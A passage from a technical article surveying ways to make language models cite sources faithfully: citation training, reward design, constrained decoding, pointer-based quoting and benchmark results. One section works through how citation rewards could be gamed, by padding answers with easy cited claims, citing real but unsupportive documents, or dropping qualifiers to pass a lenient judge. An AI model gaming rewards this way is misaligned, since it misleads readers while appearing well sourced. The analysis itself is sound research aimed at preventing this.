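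One difficulty is that a marker such as "[2]" has no fixed meaning, because it refers to a different document in every prompt. Yu, Bai and colleagues (2026), in *C2-Cite*, address this by changing how the model represents the marker. Inside a model, each token is a vector. *C2-Cite* replaces the marker's usual vector with $\mathbf{c}_i$, the average of the vectors of all the tokens in document $i$. As the model writes, a small classifier decides whether the next token should be a citation. If so, the model's current state, converted to a vector $\mathbf{z}$, determines the probability of citing each document:

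$$P(\text{cite document } i) = \frac{e^{\mathbf{c}_i \cdot \mathbf{z}}}{\sum_j e^{\mathbf{c}_j \cdot \mathbf{z}}}$$

Training penalizes wrong words, misplaced citations and citations to the wrong documents. A fourth penalty makes the model attend to earlier citations when it generates later words. On ALCE's three datasets, the best version beat Front, an earlier trained system, by an average of 5.8% in citation quality and 17.4% in answer correctness.

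An average of token vectors ignores word order, so "the drug beat the placebo" and "the placebo beat the drug" would give a marker the same vector. The model still processes the full documents and can detect the difference, but the vector used to choose the citation mostly captures the topic. None of the four penalties tests whether the document supports the sentence.

### Rewarding supported citations

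Reinforcement learning can more directly train a model to cite sources that support its claims. The model writes several answers to a question, a program scores them, and training makes the higher-scoring ones more likely, so the result depends on what the program scores.

*DR Tulu* (2025), which describes the training of a research agent, uses this reward for citations:

$$r_{\text{cit}} = 0.6\,\overline{F_1} + 0.4\,R_{\text{fmt}}$$

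The second term, $R_{\text{fmt}}$, is the share of distinct citations that point to a stored piece of source text. If the answer has no citations, the term is zero. To compute the first term, a program splits the answer into claims and a model judge scores each claim for citation recall, $r$, and precision, $p$, which mean much the same as in ALCE. If a claim has no citation, the judge decides whether it needs one, and recall is 1 if it does not and 0 if it does. The two scores combine into

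$$F_1 = \frac{2rp}{r + p}$$

or zero if both are zero, and $\overline{F_1}$ is the average over all claims.

Here is the calculation for the asthma answer, supposing that the judge gives a precision of 0.5 when one of two citations is irrelevant:

| Claim | Cites | Recall | Precision | $F_1$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attacks fell by 18% in the trial | A, B | 1 | 0.5 | 0.67 |
| The maker's head office is in Denmark | B, C | 1 | 1 | 1 |
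| The drug works equally well in children | A | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| The drug costs 40 dollars a month | none | 0 | n/a | 0 |

The average $F_1$ is 0.42. All three documents exist, so $R_{\text{fmt}}$ is 1, and the reward is $0.6 \times 0.42 + 0.4 = 0.65$. If the model deletes the two unsupported claims, the average rises to 0.83 and the reward to 0.90, as the designers would want.

But the model can also keep both unsupported claims and add six easy ones, such as "The trial lasted 12 weeks", each with a correct citation. The average $F_1$ then rises to 0.77 and the reward to 0.86, although the answer contains as many unsupported claims as before. The model is also rewarded for citing real documents that don't support its claims. An answer made up entirely of claims cited this way receives 0.4, while the same answer without citations receives zero. The citation reward by itself encourages padding,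 though a separate reward for the answer's content could discourage it.

The judge's instructions can also let overstated claims pass. *DEEPRUBRIC* (2026) uses the same weights and tells its judge to rate a claim fully supported if "most information" in it comes from the source. "The drug cuts asthma attacks by 18%" might get that rating, since its only flaw is omitting the limits on patients and duration. A model trained with this judge could learn that leaving out such limits doesn't lower its score.

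Some rewards don't require a judge. *ATTRICITE* (2026) trains a 4-billion-parameter model to find the paper that a published passage cites. The model makes eight attempts per passage, and each earns 1 for choosing the paper the author cited and 0 for any other. A program can check this reliably, but the reward measures agreement with the author, so another paper that supports the passage equally well earns nothing, and a paper the author cited wrongly earns full credit.

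Scoring systems against the citations authors chose also makes results harder to interpret. In *ReCite*, Huang, Li and colleagues (2026) trained a 4-billion-parameter system to decide where a draft needs citations, search a scholarly database, and check the titles and abstracts it finds. Because the system cites only papers from the database, it cannot invent one, but it can still cite a real paper that does not support the claim. On 200 paragraphs from computer science papers, it scored 39.2 on a strict measure that combines precision and recall. The best baseline, DeepSeek-V4-Flash, which has 284 billion parameters, scored 33.1.

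Much of that lead came from putting citations in the right places. About 44% of *ReCite*'s correctly placed citations named the right paper, compared with 43% of DeepSeek's. *ReCite* had a bigger lead on a more lenient measure, 55.1 to 36.6. Huang and colleagues used reinforcement learning only for the part that writes search queries, and the reward covered the format, the search terms and the purpose of the citation, but not whether the cited paper supported the claim.

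A reward based on how well documented an answer looks would be the easiest to exploit. Naboulsi trained a program to predict preferences from surface features of citations, without checking whether the sources existed. It rated further-trained models higher than base models 86% of the time, mainly because their output contained more citations. An evaluator who counts sources without opening them would reward fabrication in the same way. Naboulsi does not conclude that such rewards caused the fabrication, since the models may have been following the instruction to cite. Testing this would require changing the reward during training and measuring the effect.

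### Training a model to quote

In *Verifiable by Design*, Zhang, Marone and colleagues (2024) trained models to reproduce exact wording from Wikipedia with no documents in the prompt. Their method, Quote-Tuning, measures the share of an answer's 25-character stretches that appear word for word in Wikipedia. A match can be shorter than the phrase "in adults with mild asthma", which is 26 characters long.

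The model writes several answers to each question, and a program picks a pair of similar length in which one answer quotes clearly more than the other. The length rule keeps the model from learning that longer answers are better. Training then uses a method called direct preference optimization, which minimizes

$$-\log \sigma\!\left(\beta \log \frac{\pi(y_w)}{\pi_0(y_w)} - \beta \log \frac{\pi(y_l)}{\pi_0(y_l)}\right)$$

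$y_w$ is the answer that quotes more, and $y_l$ is the one that quotes less. $\pi$ is the probability that the model in training gives an answer, and $\pi_0$ is the probability before training. The function $\sigma$ converts any number to one between 0 and 1, and $\beta$ sets how strongly training keeps the model near its starting point. The loss falls as the model comes to favor the answer that quotes more.

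Quote-Tuning raised the share of quoted text in Llama 2 7B's answers from 34.9% to 54.5% on questions that people had typed into Google. Telling the model to use only information from Wikipedia gave 36.2%, and generating 32 answers and picking the one with the most quoted text gave 50.4%. Quote-Tuning also brought the answers slightly closer to the reference answers. In one example, the original model wrote that LeBron James had won the most MVP awards in American professional basketball. After training, it correctly named Kareem Abdul-Jabbar, and the phrase about his record six awards came from Wikipedia.

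The score measures how much text matches Wikipedia, but not what that text is evidence for. A model could raise it by using stock phrases that occur in many articles, or by joining fragments from different articles into a sentence that none of them supports. The trained model also does not mark where a quotation begins or which article it comes from, so a reader needs the matching program to find out. Nearly half of the text in its answers still matched nothing in Wikipedia.

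## Restricting output to real sources and exact quotations

Constrained decoding restricts a model's output more strictly than prompting or training does. At each step, a program blocks every token that would break a stated rule. With the right rule, every citation names a supplied document and every quotation matches the text of the document cited.

### Blocking tokens

Let $h$ be the text so far. The allowed set $A(h)$ contains every token that leaves at least one valid way to finish:

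$$A(h) = \{v : \text{some valid output begins with } h \text{ followed by } v\}$$

The program gives all other tokens a probability of zero, which is called masking. It then scales up the remaining probabilities so that they add up to 1 again, which is called renormalizing:

$$q(v \mid h) = \frac{P(v \mid h)}{\sum_{u \in A(h)} P(u \mid h)} \quad \text{for } v \in A(h)$$

In practice, the program sets the scores of blocked tokens to minus infinity, and the softmax then does both jobs.

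Suppose the supplied documents are titled "Trial report", "Company profile" and "Company address", and the model has just written "Company" as the start of a title. Only "profile" and "address" can follow. If the model gave these words probabilities of 0.3 and 0.1, rescaling them to sum to 1 gives 0.75 and 0.25.

A program can store even a very long list of permitted outputs as a tree in which each branch is a possible next token. In *Efficient and Asymptotically Unbiased Constrained Decoding for Large Language Models*, Ye, Jain and colleagues (2025) restricted models to lists of up to 5.9 million names. They replaced the tree with a sorted list and checked only the model's top-scoring tokens against it, which made generation up to 8.5 times faster.

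### GopherCite's state machine

A cited answer needs different rules for its different parts. GopherCite, the 2022 system that writes a claim, a document title and a quotation as one string, handles this with a state machine. This is a program that is always in one of a few states, each with its own allowed tokens. Special markers in the model's output move it from one state to the next. Menick and colleagues list seven states:

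| State | What the model may write |
|---|---|
| Before a claim | Anything |
| In the claim | Anything |
| After the claim | The start of a document title |
| In the title | The exact title of a supplied document |
| After the title | The start of a quotation |
| In the quotation | Text from the supplied documents, or the marker that ends the quotation |
| After the quotation | Anything, including a new claim |

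These rules let the model quote from any document in its input, not only the one it has just named. This made no difference when GopherCite answered test questions, because the model saw only one document per attempt. The model may also combine separate fragments into one quotation, and the examples in its prompt joined them with an ellipsis. Because the rules set no minimum fragment length, they would in principle permit a "quotation" assembled from scattered words.

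The software was also an unfinished prototype, and Menick and colleagues still had to penalize wrong titles and inexact quotations during part of training, even with the mask on.

### Why a finished quotation must be exact

A stricter machine closes both gaps. Once the model completes a title, the machine allows only one unbroken quotation from that document. Let $d$ be the document's text and $q$ the quotation so far. The argument that every finished citation is real and exact then runs as follows:

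1. In the title, the machine allows a token only if the result is still the beginning of a supplied title. It allows the closing marker only after a complete title. The finished title is therefore on the list.
2. Before the quotation starts, $q$ is empty, and so it trivially occurs in $d$.
3. If $q$ occurs in $d$, the machine allows another token $v$ only if $q$ followed by $v$ also occurs in $d$. The quotation therefore still occurs in $d$ after every token.
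4. The closing marker becomes available once $q$ has at least one token, and it does not change $q$. The finished quotation therefore appears word for word in $d$.
5. The model can end its answer only before a claim or after a quotation, so any claim it opens must receive a title and a quotation.

The model can't get stuck, because it can always close a quotation that it has started.

When the model quotes the sentence from the asthma trial, after "attacks fell by" it can only write "18%" or close the quotation, even if it would otherwise have given "28%" a probability of 0.99.

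None of these steps depends on the model's probabilities, so the guarantee holds for any model, prompt or temperature. It would hold even if a program picked allowed tokens at random, so it doesn't ensure that the quotation is relevant.

The guarantee also covers only what the model writes as a title or a quotation. In the claim itself, the model can still invent a reference or put made-up words in quotation marks, so a designer should display the checked quotations differently from the rest of the answer.

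### Conditions for the guarantee

The machine checks the quotation against the software's copy of the text, which may differ from the original document. If a scanner misread "18%" as "13%", the machine will require the quotation to contain "13%". The text also must not contain the markers that move the machine between states, or a quotation could end in the wrong place.

Token boundaries cause subtler trouble, because documents consist of characters and models write tokens. A single token can contain both the last period of a quotation and the start of the closing marker. *Flexible and Efficient Grammar-Constrained Decoding* (2025) calls this mismatch the main source of complexity in constrained-decoding software. If the program compares tokens rather than characters, it may reject a genuine quotation that the model happens to split differently. A program can avoid the problem by forbidding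 tokens that cross a boundary, but *Automata-based constraints for language model decoding* (2024) points out that this can change which output ranks best. *Tokenization as Finite-State Transduction* (Cognetta and Okazaki, 2024) gives a method that enforces a pattern of characters while keeping to the splits that the model normally uses. These difficulties affect which quotations the model can easily produce, but a program that compares the final characters will still let only exact ones through.

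The argument also applies only to finished outputs. Systems normally stop a model after a set number of tokens. In *Mitigating Bias in Locally Constrained Decoding via Tractable Proposals*, Dang, Song and colleagues (2026) point out that standard masking does not ensure a valid finish by then. For example, a model may keep opening brackets, which is allowed because it could still close them all later, but reach the token limit before closing them. In a cited answer, a long claim could use up the tokens and leave no room for its quotation.

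Dang and colleagues solve this by also counting the tokens that remain. Their program works backward from the limit to mark every state from which the model can still finish in time, and it blocks any token that leads to an unmarked state. If the shortest possible title and quotation take 12 tokens, the program makes the model end its claim while at least 12 tokens are left.

Cruder solutions have side effects. When citeformer requires a citation for every sentence, it cuts off any sentence longer than 240 characters by default and puts the citation at the cut. That could remove a qualifier such as "in adults with mild asthma" from the end of a claim. The system in *Explicit Evidence Grounding via Structured Inline Citation Generation* (Yeginbergen, Wührl and colleagues, 2026) starts over up to three times if its output doesn't fit the required form, and the output is lost if every attempt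 fails.

A builder who uses a hosted model usually can't change its token scores, but some providers offer a restricted form of masking. The builder supplies a schema, a formal description of the output, which can include a list of permitted document numbers. OpenAI's *Structured Outputs* documentation says the model will not produce a value outside such a list, but its sample code still checks whether the model refused or stopped early. Anthropic's *Structured outputs* documentation also lists refusals and early stops as exceptions.

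The rule must also list the real identifiers and not just describe their format, because a made-up identifier can fit the format. Uğur, Yılmaz and colleagues (2025) describe enforcing a format for identifiers in *Guided Decoding and Its Critical Role in Retrieval-Augmented Generation*. They tested three masking tools on Turkish legal documents with two models of about 70 billion parameters, and wrong document references still occurred at rates from 0.06% to 3.2%. The rates were mostly highest when the prompt contained no worked examples.

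### When nothing supports the claim

Because GopherCite writes the claim first, the model must then quote something even if no passage supports the claim.

Suppose the model has written "The drug works equally well in children." If it could choose freely at this point, it would write "no evidence" with probability 0.90, quote passage A with 0.06 and quote passage B with 0.04. The machine bars "no evidence", and renormalizing gives

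$$\frac{0.06}{0.06 + 0.04} = 0.60 \qquad \text{and} \qquad \frac{0.04}{0.06 + 0.04} = 0.40$$

The reader sees a real document and an exact quotation, but cannot tell from the answer that the model put 90% of its probability on having no evidence.

*The Hidden Cost of Structured Generation in LLMs* (2026) gives a formula for how far masking moves a model from its own probabilities. If the allowed tokens held a total probability of $\alpha$ before masking, the shift, measured as a Kullback–Leibler divergence, is

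$$\log \frac{1}{\alpha}$$

Here $\alpha$ is 0.10 and the shift is about 2.3. If the model had assigned the two passages a combined probability of 0.99, the shift would be 0.01. An operator who runs the model could record $\alpha$ whenever the model selects a source, and treat low values as a warning. Some warnings would be false, because $\alpha$ is also low when the model assigns most of the probability to another format.

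A more direct remedy is to add "no evidence" to the allowed outputs. In the example, the model would then choose it 90% of the time, and the software could delete the claim or label it as unsourced. This removes the guarantee that every claim has a quotation, and it works only as well as the model can detect missing evidence. Selecting the quotation first, as in the system of Slobodkin and colleagues, lets the model base the claim on it, but the claim can still go beyond the quotation.

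### How masking distorts the choice

Masking can also make the model produce a quotation to which it assigns a low probability compared with other valid ones, because the program checks only whether a valid ending exists, not how likely the model is to reach it.

Suppose a quotation can begin in two ways. The model gives opening A a probability of 0.9, but only 1% of its continuations, weighted by probability, match the document. Opening B has a probability of 0.1, and 90% of its continuations match. This could happen if A resembles a famous sentence from the model's training data that the document words differently. The constraint allows both openings because both can lead to a valid quotation, so the model picks A 90% of the time. It then has to continue with the document's text, even though it gives that text a very low probability.

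Now suppose the model wrote complete quotations without a mask, and a program kept only the exact ones. The share that began with A would be

$$\frac{0.9 \times 0.01}{0.9 \times 0.01 + 0.1 \times 0.9} = \frac{0.009}{0.099} \approx 9\%$$

So masking raises A's share from about 9% to 90%. *Approximately Aligned Decoding* (2024) explains that masking amplifies unlikely outputs because it commits the model to an opening even if the most probable continuations of that opening are errors.

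Ye and colleagues illustrate the problem with a shop that stocks used soccer shoes and soccer gloves but no new soccer shoes. When a customer asks for something related to soccer shoes, the model's probability is 0.324 for "used soccer shoes" and 0.06 for "soccer gloves". With masking, the model recommends the gloves 60% of the time, because the program blocks "shoes" only after the model has started with "soccer".

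According to *AdapTrack* (2025), if one valid output is five times as probable as another without the rule, an undistorted method should keep it five times as probable with the rule. The simplest way to achieve this is rejection sampling, which draws complete outputs and discards the invalid ones. However, nothing limits the number of tries, according to *Constrained Sampling for Language Models Should Be Easy* (2025). The example above would take about ten tries on average, but a long quotation that the model tends to get wrong could take thousands.

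Ye and colleagues keep the mask and correct for it afterward. Their program takes the total probability of the allowed tokens at each step, multiplies these totals together, and accepts the output with a probability equal to the product. If the mask blocks all the bad continuations in a single step, the product is 0.01 for a quotation that begins with A and 0.9 for one that begins with B. Accepted quotations then begin with A in 0.009 of attempts and with B in 0.09, which restores the right ratio. This takes as many tries on average as rejection sampling. But after a set number of failures, the program can choose among further masked outputs, weighted by their products, so the user always gets a valid one.

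Correcting the distortion does not help when nothing supports the claim. In the earlier example, 0.60 and 0.40 are already in the same ratio as 0.06 and 0.04, so the model is choosing correctly between the two passages. The error comes from requiring it to choose one.

### GopherCite's results

Menick and colleagues, at the AI company DeepMind, built GopherCite from Gopher, a model with 280 billion parameters. They first tried Gopher without further training, giving it search results and a few example answers. A mask limited its quotations to text from the sources, so all of them should have been exact. On questions from a forum where people ask for simple explanations, human raters judged only 20.7% of its answers both plausible and supported by the quotation. The figure was 42.1% when Gopher instead wrote an answer without evidence and a program then searched the document for the most similar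 passage.

Menick and colleagues then used Gopher to generate tens of thousands of candidate answers and had people rate them. They trained the model on about 5,000 of the answers rated good. After this short training, about 75% of its quotations were exact even without the mask.

To improve the choice of evidence, they trained a second model on about 33,000 human comparisons between pairs of answers to predict which answer people would prefer. They used its scores for reinforcement learning and to pick the best of up to 64 candidate answers. This scoring model was given the claim and the quotation but not the rest of the document. That matched what a user would see, but the model could not detect when the document's next sentence contradicted the quotation.

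Raters judged the best system's answers plausible and supported for 80% of a set of short factual questions that people had typed into Google, and for 67% of the forum questions. Reference answers and evidence selected by people scored 83.5% on the factual questions. The same trained model scored only 50.4% on the factual questions when it gave its first answer instead of picking among candidates.

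GopherCite could also abstain when its best answer had a low score. When it answered only 70% of the questions, the share of its answers that were good rose to about 90% on the factual questions and 80% on the others. But abstaining also removed some good answers. Across all the factual questions, the share with good answers fell from 80% to about 63%, while the share with bad answers fell from 20% to about 7%.

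The system did far worse on TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite popular misconceptions. Raters found 59.3% of its answers plausible and supported, but only 22.2% truthful and informative. Asked what drinking Red Bull gives you, GopherCite answered "wings" and quoted a page about the company's slogan. Menick and colleagues blame the format as well as the model, because a system that must always quote is biased toward what people have written down. Few people publish a statement that Red Bull does not make people grow wings, so the system has little to quote in support of the true answer.

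These scores come from a 2022 model, and current models choose evidence much better. The 20.7% result is still useful because it shows that most answers can be bad even when the mask works as intended.

### Could a mask guarantee support?

To guarantee that the source supports each claim, the system would have to block every token that leads to an unsupported one. That requires determining what a sentence means and whether the source establishes it, and no known program does this without error for ordinary language.

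Checking for support token by token is also difficult. "The drug cuts asthma attacks by 18%" is too broad, but the model could still continue with "in adults with mild asthma over 12 weeks", so the decoder can't reject the claim before the period. Almost any beginning has some ending that would make it supported, so a mask that blocked tokens leading to unsupported claims would rarely block anything until the sentence was nearly complete, and would in effect be a check on finished sentences.

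A designer could let a trained entailment checker do this job. The system would then guarantee that every claim passes the checker, which is weaker than a guarantee of support, because checkers make mistakes. Repeated attempts make this worse. Suppose the documents contain nothing about children, the model keeps drafting claims about children, and the checker wrongly accepts 10% of them. If errors are independent, the chance that at least one of ten drafts gets through is

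$$1 - 0.9^{10} \approx 65\%$$

The user then sees a claim that has "passed verification". A system that uses a checker this way should limit the number of attempts and abstain when they run out.

A designer can guarantee that a system's statements match its source records by restricting the language it uses. For example, the system could fill in a fixed sentence such as "In [trial], [outcome] fell by [number] in [patients]" from a database record. The meaning of the sentence is fixed in advance, so a program can check it against the record. However, the system can state only what its designers foresaw.

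### Answers made only of quotations

Another way to avoid the problem is to prevent the model from writing its own claims. If an answer consists only of exact quotations, each with its source, every statement in it appears in the source cited for it.

Exact quotations can still mislead by leaving out context. If a report states, "We found no evidence that the drug prevents attacks in children," then "the drug prevents attacks in children" is an exact quotation from it. A machine can prevent this by allowing only whole sentences, but it would still allow "Attacks fell by 18%" from a report whose next sentence reports that the difference disappeared after the researchers corrected an error. Menick and colleagues mention a similar risk across documents, where a quotation from one study can look convincing to a reader who does not know that several other studies failed to replicate its finding.

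Some true answers also can't be supported by an exact quotation. Menick and colleagues give the example "No US President was ever an AI researcher", which would require a list of every president's occupations. Another is "less than 30% of Wikipedia articles about plants contain the word 'foam'", which requires counting.

### Copying accurately

A mask ensures that a quotation occurs somewhere in the document, but not that it starts and ends in the right place. In *When Copying Is Hard*, Zhang, Gao and colleagues (2026) measured how often models reproduce a requested passage exactly, including its boundaries. The passages came from contracts, scientific articles, program code and random strings resembling security keys. Three small open models got 51.9% right on average. Larger models also struggled, and DeepSeek-V4-Pro reproduced only 56% of the contract passages exactly.

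With a mask that allowed only continuations found in the source, the model scored 51.6%, no better than without it. The mask raised the score on code from 77% to 89%, but the model scored zero on contracts, where it had to place each clause inside a structured data format. The result fits with the proof above, because text can match the source perfectly and still be the wrong passage or stop a clause too soon.

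CopyGen, the method that Zhang and colleagues propose, adds small trained components to a model whose parameters stay fixed. When the latest output matches a stretch of the source, one component decides whether to copy and another proposes how many tokens. The program then goes through the proposed tokens one by one and computes

$$\Delta = z_{\text{source}} - \max_{v \neq \text{source}} z_v$$

$\Delta$ is the model's score for the source token minus its highest score for any other token. A third component adds a learned correction to $\Delta$, and copying continues as long as the total stays above zero. In one example, the model was about to write "Ipv" in a key that contained "IPv", and the correction raised the right token's score just above its rival's. In other cases, the correction lowers the source token's score so that copying stops at the end of the requested passage.

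CopyGen raised the average from 51.9% to 70.3%, and from 91.3% to 95.2% for models already trained on the task. It also made generation about 15 times faster, because the program can output many copied tokens at once. But the components that start and stop the copying can be wrong, so CopyGen does not guarantee correct copying.

### Pointers instead of text

The most reliable way to reproduce a quotation exactly is to have ordinary software copy it instead of the model. In a pointer-based design, the model outputs only a location, such as "document 2, sentence 14", and the software looks up that sentence and inserts it. According to Willison, the developer Matt Yeung named this kind of approach Deterministic Quoting.

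The proof that every printed quotation is exact becomes very short, because the software rejects any location that does not exist and copies the text at the others. Token boundaries no longer matter, and the model can't reach its output limit halfway through a quotation. The stored text still has to be free of errors, since the software copies it as is.

Anthropic's *Citations* documentation describes a commercial version for its Claude models. The service divides plain text and PDF files into sentences, and the model can cite one sentence or several in a row. Developers can also supply their own divisions, such as the entries of a list. The model writes its citations in a standard internal format, which software converts into the quoted text and its position, given as a range of characters, pages or blocks. Customers don't pay for the quoted text as output because the model doesn't generate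 it.

In a May 2026 version of its documentation, Anthropic states that citations "are guaranteed to contain valid pointers to the provided documents." This guarantee covers the existence of the source and the wording of the quotation, but not whether a response will include a citation. In the current version, Anthropic recommends that developers who extract data check each field for a value and at least one citation, because the service guarantees neither. A prompt for structured data alone may produce few or no citations.

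The service can't cite images, or scanned pages without extractable text. It also gives the model a document's title and any background notes from the developer, but never quotes from them. A claim could therefore come from text that never appears in a citation.

Pointers also change the kind of error a model can make. If a model retypes a sentence and gets a word wrong, a program can detect the mismatch. But if it points to sentence 15 instead of 14, the software quotes the wrong sentence exactly, and only a check of the meaning can catch the error.

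### References inserted by software

The same approach works for bibliographic references. Szeider (2026), in *Unmediated AI-Assisted Scholarly Citations*, connected a model to DBLP, a database of more than six million computer science publications. A researcher might write "Devlin paper from 2018" in a draft. The model searches the database, picks a record and passes on only the record's key. The software uses that key to fetch the reference and write it to a file, so the model never handles the authors, title or page numbers.

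Szeider tested this on 104 vague descriptions of papers, such as "Grassi's paper on computer virus from 2025", in three runs with Claude Sonnet 4.5. He compared this method with ordinary web search and with a version in which the model searched the database but typed the references itself.

| Result | Web search | Database, model types | Database, software inserts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully correct | 28.2% | 47.1% | 82.7% |
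| Wrong details | 6.7% | 0% | 0% |
| Missing details or authors | 16.4% | 36.5% | 0% |
| Not found | 30.1% | 1.3% | 1.6% |
| Wrong paper | 18.6% | 15.1% | 15.7% |

Some of the wrong details from web search were plausible inventions. For example, the model changed the author "Ma'mon Abu Hammad" to "Manal Abu Hammad". Letting the software insert the reference removed every error in the details but did not improve the choice of paper. In about one case in six, the system gave a complete and accurate reference to a paper the researcher did not mean. Szeider attributes these errors to vague descriptions that fit several papers, and suggests that the system ask users which one they mean.

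## Measuring whether exact quotations support the claims

Software can guarantee that a quotation is exact, but finding out how often exact quotations support the claims next to them requires testing. In the tests below, they did so about a third to about 90% of the time, depending on the model, the text it was given when it wrote each claim, and how strict the judge was.

### Prompting, masking and repair

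Yeginbergen and colleagues built a system called FullCite to compare three ways of getting quotations from the same model. In all three, the model has to follow each claim with a document number and a quotation from that document. The simplest way relies on the prompt alone. Another masks every token that would break the format or depart from the document's text. The last lets the model write freely and then repairs any quotation that is slightly wrong, by replacing it with the most similar passage in the document that the model named. (Yeginbergen and colleagues call this "posthoc", but the model still picks the evidence as it writes.)

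To measure similarity, the repair program compares the set of words in the model's quotation, $A$, with the set in the candidate passage, $B$:

$$J(A, B) = \frac{|A \cap B|}{|A \cup B|}$$

The program accepts a passage if $J$ is at least 0.7. Suppose the model quotes the asthma report as "attacks fell by 28% on the drug". This shares six words with the matching passage in the report, and the two contain eight distinct words in total, so $J$ is 0.75 and the program restores the report's figure of "18%". The claim before the quotation may still contain the 28% figure, but a reader can now see the conflict.

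The test used two small open models, Qwen3-8B and Gemma 3 12B, and three question sets: ASQA (580 general-knowledge questions), BioASQ (678 biomedical questions) and ExpertQA (1,519 questions from 32 fields). Every question came with documents that contained the evidence. The table shows how closely the quoted passages matched reference passages, on a scale from 0 to 100. People marked the reference passages for BioASQ, while GPT-5.4-mini extracted those for the other two sets and the researchers reviewed them.

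| Method | ASQA: Qwen | ASQA: Gemma | BioASQ: Qwen | BioASQ: Gemma | ExpertQA: Qwen | ExpertQA: Gemma |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt alone | 12.80 | 12.42 | 6.18 | 28.84 | 5.56 | 16.01 |
| Masking | 55.11 | 29.99 | 17.35 | 20.76 | 27.23 | 27.34 |
| Repair | 61.87 | 41.80 | 24.23 | 20.90 | 28.44 | 30.13 |

Masking helped in five of the six cases, and repair did better than masking in all six, though sometimes only slightly. A likely reason is that masking can commit the model to a passage that only starts with the right words, while repair works from the model's whole attempted quotation. In the sixth case, Gemma on BioASQ, masking lowered the score from 28.84 to 20.76. Repair lowered it almost as much, so blocking tokens can't be the whole cause.

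The ASQA gains are hard to interpret because FullCite often refused to answer. If three retries fail to produce the required form, it replies that it cannot answer from the documents. On ASQA this happened for 41.7% of questions with repair and 56.6% with masking, but for almost none with the prompt alone. If refusals counted as zero, a refusal rate of 56.6% would cap the score at 43.4, so Qwen's 55.11 probably covers only the questions it answered, which may have been the easier ones. Some refusals were surely right. Yeginbergen and colleagues had already removed about 350 ASQA questions whose documents gave only background, and they suspect that some of the remaining documents also lack explicit evidence.

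The models mostly cited the first two documents, and neither masking nor repair changed that. BioASQ supplies five relevant documents per question, so an even spread would put 40% of citations on the first two. Those two received 81.8% with the prompt alone and 83.9% with masking. Masking allows the model to quote any document but doesn't make it consider them all. Testers can check whether a system favors early documents by shuffling them and asking again.

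Repair and masking both lowered the score for correct yes/no answers. On BioASQ, it fell from 81.77 with the prompt alone to 69.47 with repair and 63.88 with masking, and ExpertQA showed a similar drop. Yeginbergen and colleagues regard the prompt's higher score as an artifact, because models given only the prompt often answered yes or no without citing anything. Their citation rate on these BioASQ questions was 35.6%, compared with about 90% for the other methods. But the score counts only whether the answer is right, so omitting citations cannot raise it directly. It seems more likely that requiring citations made the models get some answers wrong. On BioASQ's other question types, both methods brought the answers closer to the reference answers.

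A system can also find the reference passage that answers a question but attach it to a claim the passage doesn't support. Yeginbergen and colleagues tested plain after-the-fact citation on answers written by Gemma. On ASQA, where each question came with fewer than two documents on average, this method had the best score, 75.07, but its quotations were the least similar in meaning to the claims they accompanied.

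When GPT-5.4 rated support directly, every method had a high average score, and repair had the highest. Two of the authors rated a sample of 50 examples in the same way. The authors caution that the sample is small, that their automatic measures do not fully capture support, and that larger models might behave differently.

### What the model sees when it writes the claim

A rival system, ReClaim, shows more clearly whether quotations support claims. *Ground Every Sentence* (Xia, Wang and colleagues, 2024) describes how its model chooses a quotation before writing each claim. A mask limits the model to quoting whole sentences from the supplied passages, so every quotation is exact.

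Xia and colleagues trained two versions of ReClaim from the same 8-billion-parameter model. In one, a single model writes both quotations and claims with all the passages in view. In the other, one model selects quotations from the passages, and a separate model writes the claims while seeing only the quotations and the earlier claims. An entailment checker then judged whether the quotations supported each sentence of the answers:

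| What the claim writer sees | ASQA | ELI5 | ExpertQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| All passages | 68.2% | 69.4% | 70.0% |
| Only quotations and earlier claims | 92.1% | 89.9% | 90.1% |

The quotations were equally exact in both versions, so exactness cannot explain a gap of 20 points or more. A model that is given all the passages can draw on text outside the quotation, as in the evidence-first system of Slobodkin and colleagues. Withholding the passages prevents this, though the model can still add information learned in training.

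The 90% figure is probably somewhat too high, because Xia and colleagues used the same entailment checker to select their training examples and to grade the results. The model therefore learned from examples that this checker had rated highly. The restriction also caused answers on ELI5 and ExpertQA to contain slightly fewer of the expected points. In a more extreme version, the claim writer just summarized the latest quotation. Support rose to between 94.5% and 97.7%, but on ASQA the answers contained only 33.0% of the expected facts, down from 53.5%.

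A support score is meaningful only for quotations that have already been found to match the source. The checker compares a claim with whatever the model presents as its quotation, and a quotation that the model has altered or made up can support the claim perfectly. When ReClaim ran without a mask, only about 72% to 78% of the quoted text matched the passages, yet the checker judged 78% to 80% of the sentences from a prompted 8-billion-parameter model to be supported, a higher share than for the masked single model.

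Yeginbergen and colleagues ran ReClaim on their own question sets. With Qwen, it was better than FullCite's masking at finding the reference evidence on all three sets, most clearly on BioASQ (43.96 against 17.35). With Gemma, it did much worse on BioASQ and ExpertQA. They describe ReClaim as writing the claim before the evidence, but the original design does the reverse, so this may not be a fair test of it.

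*Guidance*, presented at the ICML machine-learning conference in 2026, goes further by having a program, rather than the model, supply the wording of some claims. The program first builds a pool of facts from the documents and splits each into a beginning and an ending. It then looks slightly ahead as the model writes, and if the model seems about to state something that matches a stored beginning, the program inserts the stored fact with its citation. This improved a combined measure of citation precision and recall by 11.2% over the best earlier method on the long documents of LongBench-Cite. The method needs no training, but it depends on how accurately the program extracted the facts and whether they keep their meaning in the new text.

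### Following clinical claims from citation to full support

*Verifiable by Construction* tests much stronger models and measures separately, at each step, whether quotations are exact and whether they support the claims. Zhang and colleagues used GPT-4o-mini to write 222 questions, such as what blood pressure to aim for in a particular patient, from 74 subsections of four American guidelines on heart disease, blood pressure, cholesterol and diabetes. One model retrieved the relevant guideline sections for each question, and all 14 tested models received the same sections. The researchers prompted each model to answer in two or three short sentences, with a short verbatim quotation after each claim.

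A model then picked out the sentences that made a clinical claim, and each claim went through four checks: whether it had a citation, whether at least one of its quotations appeared in the cited section, whether the quotations supported at least part of the claim, and whether they supported all of it. The table shows the percentage of all claims that passed each check, for nine of the models.

| Model | Cited | Exactly quoted | At least partly supported | Fully supported |
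|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini | 100.0 | 99.1 | 98.9 | 78.3 |
| GPT-5.4 | 99.8 | 98.3 | 98.3 | 75.6 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 100.0 | 100.0 | 99.8 | 73.5 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 98.5 | 97.6 | 97.4 | 72.0 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 98.0 | 98.0 | 97.7 | 37.1 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 95.0 | 94.5 | 93.6 | 36.4 |
| Kimi K3 | 98.5 | 97.9 | 97.3 | 33.1 |
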